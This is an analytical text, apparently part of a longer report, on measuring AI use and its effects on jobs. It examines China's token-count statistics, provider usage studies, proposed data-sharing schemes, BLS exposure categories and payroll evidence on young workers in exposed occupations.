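Reasoning models add tokens by working through a problem before they answer. A 100-token question with a 200-token answer counts as 300 tokens. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the count is 5,300, even if the answer is the same.

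AI agents have the largest effect. As TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes, they repeatedly look things up, read context, call tools and process the results. At each step the model usually reads the whole history of the task again. If the task starts with *s* tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds *g* tokens to the history, then over *n* steps the model reads

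*n* × *s* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 tokens.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,000, half written by the model and half returned by a tool. Over 20 steps the model reads 290,000 tokens and writes 10,000, for a total of 300,000. Only about 25,000 of these are new text, and the rest are repeats the model reads again. For the same task, an agent that needs 40 steps uses 1,000,000 tokens, and one that needs 10 uses 100,000. A better agent can therefore lower the token count while doing the same work.

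Providers often store text that the model has already processed and charge less when it comes up again. Including these cached tokens could make a statistic several times larger. Whether to include them has become more important as agents spread. An Alibaba Cloud vice-president said that in February 2026 agents' automatic calls used more tokens than people's requests for the first time, according to 中国城市报 (2026).

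Tokens also differ in how much computing they need and in price. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about ten times as much computing per token as one that uses 10 billion. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and others, gives a standardised price of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models in 2026 and about 117.8 yuan for typical foreign ones. A foreign token therefore costs nearly nine times as much as a Chinese one, but a plain count gives them equal weight. A statistical agency could weight tokens by price, as it does when it adds up cars and bicycles in industrial output.

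### China's daily count

The National Data Administration, a government agency founded in 2023, publishes the Chinese series. *Surge of 'tokens' signals fresh opportunities* (Cheng, 2026) reports the series' main figures from a press conference by the agency's head, Liu Liehong. The level for the start of 2025 comes from the agency's yearly survey, reported in CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). The two figures for June 2026 come from research institutes under the industry ministry.

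| Period | Tokens a day | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
| Start of 2025 | over 1 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2025 | over 30 trillion | National Data Administration |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | National Data Administration |
| June 2026 | over 175 trillion | CCID |
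| June 2026 | about 500 trillion | CAICT |

China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026, according to *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026). Divided among them, 140 trillion tokens a day is about 200,000 per user, which would take about ten hours to read. Most of the volume must therefore come from software, re-reading, and heavy uses such as video.

The agency has published the rules of its yearly survey but not a method for the token count. The National Bureau of Statistics approved the rules, which appear in 国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025). The law requires truthful answers and forbids releasing data that identify a respondent. The survey starts from the national business register and covers state-owned groups, laboratories and some banks. It also covers information technology companies that have revenue of at least 20 million yuan and spend at least a tenth of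 it on data technology. Other companies must have revenue of at least 100 million yuan and their own data centre or private cloud.

On the forms issued in January 2025, technology companies report how many large models they have and how many times a week these are used. The forms have no question about tokens, so the token figures must come from a later version or from another source. The agency has changed the questions before. The report for 2024 introduced new indicators on AI and large models, according to *The Effects of Combined Policies Become Evident* (2025).

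The yearly survey cannot be the source of the March 2026 figure, which Liu announced on 24 March, before the month was over. The survey covers a calendar year, and answers are due by the end of the following February. The agency must have a faster way to collect data, perhaps direct reports from the largest providers, but the rules do not describe one.

It is also unclear whose tokens the series counts. Most reports describe the figure as China's use, but BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, describes the same 140 trillion as the consumption of Chinese models. Unlike a count of use in China, a count of Chinese models would include a Brazilian developer who calls a Chinese model on a server in China and exclude a Shanghai company that uses an American model. The difference between the two counts will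 grow if China succeeds in selling AI processing abroad, which Liu has presented as a new export.

Chinese reports also often attach the word for "times" to token counts, which makes it hard to tell tokens from requests. In 中国城市报, a data company's chairman puts the company's volume at 40 to 50 billion "times" a day. Since one request can contain thousands of tokens, a respondent who confuses the two could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

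In November 2026 Liu said the agency would improve the standards for metering and billing tokens, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026). Better standards would make later figures more reliable, but could also make them not comparable with earlier ones.

### Two figures for June 2026

CCID's figure of 175 trillion for June 2026, from 中国网's *最新报告显示我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026), implies that use grew by a quarter in the three months after March, while the figure of 500 trillion implies that it more than tripled. The higher figure first circulated in August, in a report by the state broadcaster. The text of that report, in 华尔街见闻's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, does not say who compiled the figure. CAICT's report followed in October. *Libro azul de Wuzhen*, which describes an official report based partly on data from the National Data Administration, still gave the March figure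 in November.

The higher figure looks surprising given the growth in computing capacity, though that growth does not rule it out. China's AI chip capacity reached 2,185 exaFLOPS at the end of June, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). That is about 37 percent more than at the end of 2025, if the two totals count the same things. Better software can also get more from each chip, and 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes a system that handles 75 percent more requests on the same hardware. Together these gains would allow about 2.4 times as many tokens, but going from 100 to 500 trillion is a fivefold increase. Smaller models, busier chips or more cached text could account for the rest.

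A forecast of when China will pass 1,000 trillion tokens a day depends heavily on the source. If use keeps growing at the rate that took it from 100 trillion in December 2025 to 175 trillion in June 2026, China will pass that mark in early 2028. In CAICT's report, use almost quadrupled over the same six months, and at that pace China would have passed the mark around the end of September 2026.

Government policy can also directly change token counts. Many local governments offer small firms token vouchers and token loans, according to Xinhua. These may lead to useful work, but they also encourage firms to use tokens they would not have paid for.

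### Checking the 2025 total

The survey report for 2025 also gives a total for the year of about 21,100 trillion tokens, or 58 trillion a day. This is hard to reconcile with the daily levels. A straight line from 1 trillion at the start of the year to 100 trillion at the end averages 50.5 trillion. The growth is supposed to have been exponential, and growth at a constant percentage would average only

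(100 − 1) ÷ ln 100 ≈ 21.5 trillion a day,

because most of the rise would come late in the year. Including the June figure does not help. Straight lines from 1 to 30 to 100 trillion average about 40 trillion a day. For the total to be right with that first half, use would have had to average 99 trillion a day from July to December, which is about the level reported for the end of the year.

These figures may all be correct. The daily levels are round numbers, and several are minimums. CAICT's comparison implies that the level in December 2025 was a little above 125 trillion. A straight line from 1 trillion to 125 trillion averages 63 trillion, which would fit the total well, but only if the June figure is left out. Including it lowers the average to 47 trillion.

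Differences in coverage could explain the rest. The yearly survey may include use that the faster count misses, such as models that organisations run on their own machines. The faster count may also have started with a few providers and added others during the year. In that case, the early levels are too low, and part of the hundredfold growth comes from wider coverage. The consultancy iiMedia (艾媒咨询) gives a higher total for 2025, about 24,600 trillion, in its *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026).

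Company figures raise a similar problem. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reported 120 trillion tokens a day for its Doubao models. That is 86 percent of the national figure for March 2026 and would leave 20 trillion for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else. In December 2025 ByteDance reported just over 50 trillion, about half of the national level. If all four figures covered the same things, use of all other companies' models would have fallen from about 50 to 20 trillion in three months, during a boom. ByteDance more likely counts something the national series leaves out, such as calls from its own apps, users abroad or cached tokens. The agency could resolve this by listing the companies it covers and the kinds of token it counts, without publishing any company's figure.

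### What AI companies publish about their users

A token count does not show what people use AI for, but AI companies can find out from the conversations they hold. Anthropic's first Economic Index report, from February 2025, classified more than four million conversations with its chatbot Claude. A model matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people do in each occupation, and the researchers saw only the totals. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the use. The report also classified 57 percent of use as augmentation, in which the person and the model work on a task together, and 43 percent as automation, in which the model does the task with little involvement from the person.

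In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists published a similar study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, which classified messages by topic and by whether they were for work. By June 2025, about 73 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. For a subset of users, the researchers matched messages to job information in a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 people. Statistical agencies handle confidential records in a similar way.

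Programming and mathematical tasks made up 37 percent of the conversations in Anthropic's study, while programming made up only about 4 percent of the messages in OpenAI's. The two companies counted different units, but most of the gap is probably due to their different customers. An estimate for the whole economy based on either company alone would be badly wrong.

OpenAI's study covered only consumer accounts, so it left out companies' subscriptions and software that calls the models directly, where much of the automated use takes place. Later in 2025, Anthropic examined such direct calls by businesses and classified 77 percent as automation, compared with about half of the conversations in its chatbot.

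Marketplaces that sell access to many companies' models cover more providers than a single company's records, but they count only use bought through them. Xinhua cites data from one of them, OpenRouter, showing that by late July 2026 Chinese models had processed more tokens there than American ones for 13 weeks in a row. Developers who compare prices are probably common on OpenRouter, while a bank that uses OpenAI's models under a direct contract does not appear in its data.

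None of these records show whether the user's employer benefited, or even who the employer is. The companies also choose when to publish and which categories to use, so a forecaster cannot rely on getting the same table next year.

### Matching customers to the business register

A statistical agency could solve part of this by matching AI providers' business customers to its business register. Each provider would send the agency a confidential list of these customers' names, addresses, tax numbers where available, and monthly tokens or spending. The agency would find each customer in the register, attach its industry, size and location, and remove the name. It could then publish token use by industry or per employee. The providers would not see the register or each other's lists, and statistical confidentiality rules would cover the data.

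Matching would also show how accurate the existing surveys are. If 1,000 firms that answered the Business Trends and Outlook Survey are paying AI customers, but only 600 reported using AI, the survey missed 40 percent of them. The agency could also compare the firms that answered with the much larger number that did not. If 20 percent of respondents and 15 percent of nonrespondents have a paid account, the agency would have a direct estimate of nonresponse bias.

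The agency would assign some model use to the wrong industry and miss some business use. A software company may buy tokens for an accounting program that 50,000 shops use, and the agency would credit all those tokens to the software industry. Businesses that reach a model through a cloud company may be on the cloud company's customer list instead of the developer's. Employees who use personal accounts would not appear as business customers. To reduce these errors, the agency would also have to get customer lists from resellers and cloud companies.

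Disclosure control would apply to the providers as well as to their customers. Even if thousands of firms in an industry used AI, the agency would have to withhold the industry's token total if two providers supplied nearly all the tokens.

### The Workforce Transparency Act

The U.S. Senate bill *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would set up a voluntary scheme that collects much less detail. AI providers and their large customers could send the Department of Labor data on how use divides among broad activities such as writing, coding or translation, with breakdowns by area, by adult age group and over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would run the scheme in coordination with the Census Bureau and publish the results in an online database.

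The data would have to be at least 91 days old when a company submits them, so the database would be slower than the fortnightly business survey but much faster than the yearly ones. A company's first submission would cover the previous two years.

The bill bars companies from submitting data on a particular employer or customer, as well as anything their contracts or privacy policies prevent them from sharing. The agency therefore could not use the scheme to match customers to the business register.

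The agency might not be able to measure the volume of use either. The bill lists the distribution of interactions across activities but does not mention their total number. Without totals, the agency cannot correctly combine percentages from different providers. Suppose coding makes up 40 percent of one provider's billion interactions and 5 percent of another's nine billion. The average of the two percentages is 22.5, but coding makes up only 8.5 percent of the ten billion interactions.

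The published data could not name the companies that took part. If a large provider joined or left, the figures could change sharply and readers would not know why. Providers could leave at any time, and the bill forbids federal agencies from treating a company less favourably for not taking part. The department could go to court only over knowing and wilful misrepresentation. Its guidance on common formats and categories would not be binding.

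Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the bill on 30 April 2026, and it went to the Senate committee responsible for labour. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Department of Labor can seek data from companies without the bill. By May 2026 it was already seeking voluntary data-sharing agreements with technology companies and other large firms, according to The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder*. The Conference Board, a business research group, warns that participants may not represent the economy and that firms where AI has had sensitive effects on staff may stay out. Their absence would bias the data, because they are the firms of most interest to someone studying job losses.

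### Use that no provider records

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and the developer then doesn't see the requests or tokens. BOFIT cites media reports that several European firms, including Siemens, have been experimenting with Chinese open-weight models in their own systems. Companies with confidential data have a particular reason to run models themselves, so the use missing from provider records is probably concentrated in certain industries.

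Download counts are a poor measure of model use. An official of China's industry ministry said Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, according to Xinhua. But a whole company can use a model for a year after downloading it once, or never run it at all, and automated systems may download the same model again each time they start a new server.

A firm's AI use can seem to fall in a provider's records when the firm moves work to its own machines. If a bank uses 2 billion tokens a day through a provider and moves three-quarters of that work to its own servers, its recorded use falls by 75 percent, although it uses as much AI as before.

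China's survey comes close to covering this kind of use, because it includes large companies outside the technology industry that have their own data centres. On the 2025 form, these companies report what they spend on AI and how much data they use to train it, but not how often they run models. An agency could add a question on tokens, since the software that runs a model can usually log them. Few enough firms have their own AI servers for a survey to cover most of them, but it would still miss models that run on ordinary laptops and phones.

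## Employment in occupations exposed to AI

Token counts and surveys of AI use don't measure what happens to jobs, so researchers estimate AI's effect indirectly. They attach exposure scores to employment data and compare job growth in more and less exposed occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several prominent studies of this kind, whose results conflict. One study of payroll records finds that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers, while most studies of official surveys find no clear effect.

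### From task ratings to a difference in differences

Most exposure scores start from the task lists in O*NET, the US government's occupation database. In one widely used method, people and a language model rate whether such a model could at least halve the time a task takes. In the version most studies use, a task counts fully if the model could do this alone and half if it would need extra software. If an occupation has 20 equally important tasks, of which 8 count fully and 6 count half, its score is

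(8 + 6 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.55.

Researchers then group occupations by score, often into quintiles (five equal groups). *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of returns to schooling and experience, compares only the top and bottom quarters, because the occupations in between are not clearly exposed or unexposed. Management, business, legal and computer occupations rank at the top, and manual and service occupations rank at the bottom.

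The comparison itself is a difference in differences:

estimated effect = growth in exposed occupations − growth in less exposed occupations.

If employment falls from 1,000 to 970 in the exposed group and rises from 1,000 to 1,020 in the other, the estimate is −3 − 2 = −5 percentage points. This is the effect of AI only if the exposed occupations would also have grown by 2 percent without it. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. They can check whether employment in the two groups moved alike before AI arrived, but not whether it would have kept doing so without AI. Lawyers and roofers face different interest rates, customers and school systems, so the assumption can fail in many ways.

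The method also assumes that AI does not affect employment in the comparison group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 exposed workers lose their jobs to AI and all find work in the less exposed group, which also has 1,000 workers. The estimate would be −4 percentage points, although the exposed group shrank by 2 percent and nobody is out of work. If AI instead cut employment in both groups by 3 percent, the estimate would be zero. A difference in differences measures the change in one group's employment relative to another's, not the number of jobs a country has lost to AI.

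### The official exposure categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The bureau combined five existing scores, three theoretical and two based on records of actual use, and did not rate any tasks itself.

One of the theoretical scores comes from a survey that asked people whether ten AI applications, such as image recognition, relate to the abilities a job requires. The other two are based on ratings of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The scores based on use come from Anthropic and Microsoft, which matched conversations with Claude and Copilot to tasks or work activities. Anthropic's score gives more weight to tasks that people hand over to the model than to those they work on with it.

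These scores have different scales, so the bureau converted each one to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two use-based ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 and use-based ranks of 0.50 and 0.70 has medians of 0.80 and 0.60. An algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into categories. At least one score was missing for 75 occupations, and the bureau predicted the missing scores from the occupation's other scores and its broad occupational group.

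The highest category contains 206 occupations, according to TechInformed. They include customer service representatives, whose numbers the bureau expects to fall by 2035, and web developers, whose numbers it expects to rise. The bureau warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment or wages, or estimates of how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers. They also do not distinguish between AI that does a task for workers and AI that helps them do it.

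The categories are based on ranks, so they cannot show AI becoming more capable. If every occupation's score doubled, no rank would change. The theoretical scores also assume the AI of mid-2023 at the latest, and most of the five ignore image and video generation. The categories are still useful to researchers, who can now use one public classification instead of each choosing the score that suits them. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) is already working to combine its employment data with measures like these, according to its *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*.

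### Eighteen occupations and one exception

The results depend heavily on which occupations count as exposed. An older and much shorter list, from November 2024, has 18 occupations that the bureau named as examples where it was reasonable to expect an effect from AI. Together they had about 10 million jobs. Their employment fell by 0.2 percent from May 2024 to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, a Bloomberg story in the Daily Herald. That gap of 1.0 percentage point amounts to about 100,000 fewer jobs than if the 18 occupations had grown at the overall rate.

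The list includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing quickly because health care is expanding. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6 percent, and excluding medical secretaries widens the gap to −2.4 points. If medical secretaries held a tenth of the group's 10 million jobs, the other occupations lost about 144,000 jobs. The whole group lost only about 20,000, so medical secretaries would have gained about 124,000.

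Leaving them out is reasonable, since the growth of health care has little to do with AI. But the result depends just as much on customer service representatives, who lost 130,180 jobs, about nine-tenths of the loss in the 17 occupations. With both groups left out, employment in the other 16 occupations fell by about 0.2 percent, the same as for all 18. The story also lists a 20.8 percent decline since May 2022 among broadcast announcers and disc jockeys, whose work was under pressure from streaming before generative AI. The bureau cautioned that its list "should not be considered exhaustive or definitive".

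The figures come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a survey of employers. It has much more detail on occupations than household surveys but does not cover the self-employed. Chmura's *2018 Hybrid SOC Codes in JobsEQ*, a note by a labour market data company, says that the survey collects its data over three years. A sudden fall in an occupation's employment may therefore take time to appear in full.

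### How small groups get lost in the household survey

The Current Population Survey is more frequent and records age, so in principle it can show how young workers in exposed occupations are faring. It covers roughly 60,000 households a month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). That sample is large enough to estimate a national unemployment rate, but Goldschlag calls the survey inappropriate for studying groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25.

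The reason is sampling error. For a small group with *n* respondents, the standard error of its estimated size is about 1 ÷ √*n* of that size. With 55 respondents this is 13.5 percent. The formula that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for employment levels has the form

standard error = √(*ax*² + *bx*),

where *x* is the estimated number of people, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the survey's design. For a small group the first term hardly matters. If *b* is 2,500 and each of the 55 respondents stands for 2,500 people, the group has an estimated 137,500 members and a standard error of about 18,500, which is again 13.5 percent. A larger *b*, to allow for the fact that the survey samples neighbouring households together, would make the error larger.

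A 95 percent margin of error is about twice the standard error, or plus or minus 26 percent. For the change between two months several years apart, the margin is about 37 percent because both monthly estimates have sampling error, so the survey would not reliably detect the loss of a quarter of the group's members.

Averaging over a year reduces the error less than twelve independent monthly samples would. The survey interviews a household for four months, leaves it out for eight and then interviews it for four more, so a year's data contain only about 3.4 times as many different households as a single month's. If few members of the group change occupation during the year, the margin of error for the change between two distant yearly averages is about 21 percent, slightly more than the 19 percent gap in the payroll study. Researchers can reduce the error by combining many occupations, but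 the combined data do not show which occupations are changing. A group of 1,500 respondents has a standard error of 2.6 percent.

Beech (2026) notes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that the survey's response rate has also declined over the past decade. If the rate fell from 90 to 70 percent, the number of respondents would fall from 55 to 43, and the standard error would rise from 13.5 to about 15 percent. Nonresponse bias would be a more serious problem, for example if people who have lost work became less likely to answer.

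The Census Bureau has been preparing a redesign of the Current Population Survey that would let households answer online. Brookings' *Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) announced a public event on the subject for October 2026. Online answers could raise the response rate, but people may describe their jobs differently on a form than to an interviewer. Unless the bureau runs both versions side by side for a while, a change in recorded occupations caused by the redesign could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

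The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, proposes adding three monthly questions on whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Researchers could then compare AI users with non-users in the same occupation instead of relying on exposure scores. However, the questions would not enlarge the sample, and people who take up AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

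### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) avoids the small samples by using records from ADP, a payroll company. The latest version, from August 2026, follows a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into quintiles by the task-based score described above.

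From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The difference is 21 percentage points. The headline figure of 19 percent expresses the same gap relative to the level that employment would have reached by growing 10 percent:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19 percent lower.

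There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employment of workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no widespread job losses.

The gap has grown from 15 percent in July 2025, but comparing the headline figures from successive versions gives the wrong trend. Earlier versions used a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, and gave 13 percent for July 2025 and 16 percent for September 2025. The new version uses the simple comparison above. The summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), acknowledges that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of specification since the data processing was improved.

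The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. This makes the effect harder to find in unemployment figures. The Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job have no occupation that can be scored for AI exposure.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, measures exposure to AI by college major instead of occupation. It finds that among the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, the latter partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

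### Interest rates, remote work and education

Other changes that could affect office jobs happened at about the same time. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Remote work, which spread during the pandemic, may make employers less willing to train beginners. In a 2026 working paper from the Economic Innovation Group, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet call the AI explanation of the payroll results flawed and point to interest rates as an alternative.

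Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows the employment change for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed, in firms they could follow from 2018.

| Occupations compared at similar levels of | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −17.9 | 3.6 |
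| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work offered in job postings | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Suitability for telework | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote job postings and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates appear to explain almost none of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that it kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. In a Census Bureau study, Tucker found a 12.4 percent decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 24 in more exposed industries, and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

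Remote work also explains little in the payroll data, where the gap appears even in occupations that people cannot do from home. Lambert and Schindler reached the opposite conclusion from online professional profiles and job postings. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the data, though the two teams also identified junior workers differently.

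Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and making all three adjustments together leaves it statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because AI is good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes some of the effect they want to measure. If the pandemic instead damaged students' education and made recent graduates less attractive to employers, the adjustment is correct. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data contain few comparisons that could distinguish between these two explanations.

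Employment in the exposed occupations also diverged from employment in the others before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, early in the pandemic, it had gained about 13 points on the least exposed occupations, and then it fell back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this gain had fully disappeared by November 2022, so a return to normal would have ended then, but exposed occupations went on to lose about another 17 points. This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but it does not rule out other lasting changes that began in the pandemic, including the damage to education.

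Their strongest evidence that AI is the cause comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They separated occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI (automated use) from those where people mostly work with it. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automated use, and this relationship weakened steadily with age. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. Still, the tasks people hand over to Claude may also be ones that firms were already outsourcing or simplifying.

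Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that young workers in exposed occupations suffered similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when generative AI did not exist. Hiring of all workers has been slow since 2022, which hurts people entering the labour market most. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that AI adoption was not the main cause of the fall in early-career employment in Denmark. The decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged the use of AI.

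### Why official data show less

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, uses the Current Population Survey to track how the mix of occupations changes. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived* reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release, and that exposure was not rising among the unemployed. beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reproduces the lab's October 2025 finding that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, a trend that began before AI was in wide use. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no clear signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

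The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) sorted workers into quintiles by AI exposure and found that the most exposed were better paid and less likely to be unemployed. This is weak evidence of AI's effects, since lawyers and managers were better off than labourers long before ChatGPT. The group also found little difference between quintiles in how employment outcomes had changed. But Goldschlag cites another study, based on the same survey, that linked exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that the occupations where young graduates tend to work had mostly grown since 2023.

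Most of these results are compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of its sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022. Young workers in those quintiles therefore held less than 6 percent of all jobs in the sample. A 19 percent shortfall among them amounts to about 1 percent of total employment, which would barely show in a measure covering workers of all ages.

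Meng and Chen calculated how large an effect the official data could have missed. From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. In the benchmark case, employers turn all the saved time into job cuts, and employment falls by about 0.36 percent for each 1 percent of working time done with AI. When Meng and Chen repeated the Yale comparison with survey data, they could exclude only falls greater than 0.39 percent, so they could not rule out the benchmark case. In a workforce of 160 million, it would mean 2.2 to 3.5 million fewer jobs.

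The bound is only just above the benchmark, so slightly better data might exclude the benchmark. The bound also depends on strong assumptions, such as that every occupation responds to AI in the same way. But it shows that finding "no clear effect" in the household survey is much weaker evidence than finding "no effect" would be.

Meng and Chen also used the employer survey to compare 686 occupations. From May 2022 to May 2025, employment grew about 2.7 percent less for each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI. From 2016 to 2019, before generative AI, the difference was 1.6 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they compared occupations only within the same broad group, the 2022–2025 difference shrank to 0.7 percent and was also indistinguishable from zero. Much of the apparent effect could therefore reflect older differences between broad groups,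 such as office work and health care.

The payroll study draws on ADP's clients, which are not a random sample of employers. Its fixed set of firms includes few with under ten employees and no new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau household survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the survey, where the 95 percent interval ran from a gap of 5.5 points to a 1.1-point advantage for the most exposed.

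The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the exposed occupations lost 7.4 points in the payroll data but gained 24.5 in the survey. Part of the discrepancy may exist because the Census Bureau changed its method for estimating immigration, which altered the survey's 2024 weights. Unweighted counts of respondents give an overall gap of 4.7 points. A forecaster should therefore take the decline in white-collar industries seriously, but not apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

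### Jobs that the occupation codes hide

All these studies depend on occupation codes, which US agencies take from the Standard Occupational Classification. Its current version dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. People whose job is to check the output of AI models have no code of their own and may be counted in a leftover category such as "computer occupations, all other". Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* argues that jobs that emerge from new technologies are hard to identify in standard labour market data.

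Reclassifying workers whose jobs change can make AI's effect on employment look worse than it is. For example, a company with 1,000 customer service representatives might move 200 of them to supervising a chatbot. If the new job is classified as a computer occupation, the company's customer service employment drops by 20 percent, although nobody has left. The corresponding gain is hard to see because it is counted in a broad category with many other jobs.

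A job can also change without its occupation code changing. A translator who used to write every sentence and now corrects machine translations keeps the same code. If the work takes half as long and pays half as much per page, the number of translators may stay the same for years while their hours or earnings fall. The exposure score does not reflect such changes either, because it is based on the occupation's tasks at one point in time and will be out of date if AI takes over the exposed tasks and workers move to other tasks.

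When agencies revise occupation codes, they create a break in the data series. Chmura describes how the Bureau of Labor Statistics used temporary "hybrid" codes to move from the 2010 to the 2018 classification, because its three-year employer survey included answers coded under both. Researchers who need a longer series use a weighted bridge, as in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If an old code was split into two new ones, with 60 percent of workers in an occupation scored 0.8 for AI exposure and 40 percent in one scored 0.3, the bridge gives the old code a score of 0.6. This is a fair average, but it cannot show whether the more exposed part was already shrinking before the split.

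Private payroll data have coding problems too. Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the ADP sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill many of the gaps with a title the same worker had at another time. They report that the filled-in titles have little effect on their main findings. They also have to convert the exposure scores from the 2018 occupation codes to the 2010 codes in ADP's records.

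Agencies could reduce these problems before the next revision of the occupational classification. They already collect people's own descriptions of their work before assigning a code. They could search these descriptions every year for new kinds of job and publish counts where confidentiality rules allow. When a new classification is introduced, they could assign both old and new codes to the same answers for a year or two. O*NET would also need more frequent updates, since exposure scores are based on its task lists. In a letter to the Department of Labor, reproduced in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025), economists asked for more investment in O*NET and the Current Population Survey, partly to find out what is happening to entry-level jobs.

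## Employers' own reports of jobs gained or lost to AI

An agency can ask employers how AI has changed their workforce instead of inferring its effect from occupation data. An employer usually knows better than an outside economist why it cut or added staff. So far, most employers report no change from AI, but their answers depend on who is asked, the period the question covers and what the employer stands to gain or lose by blaming AI.

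### What the Census Bureau asked

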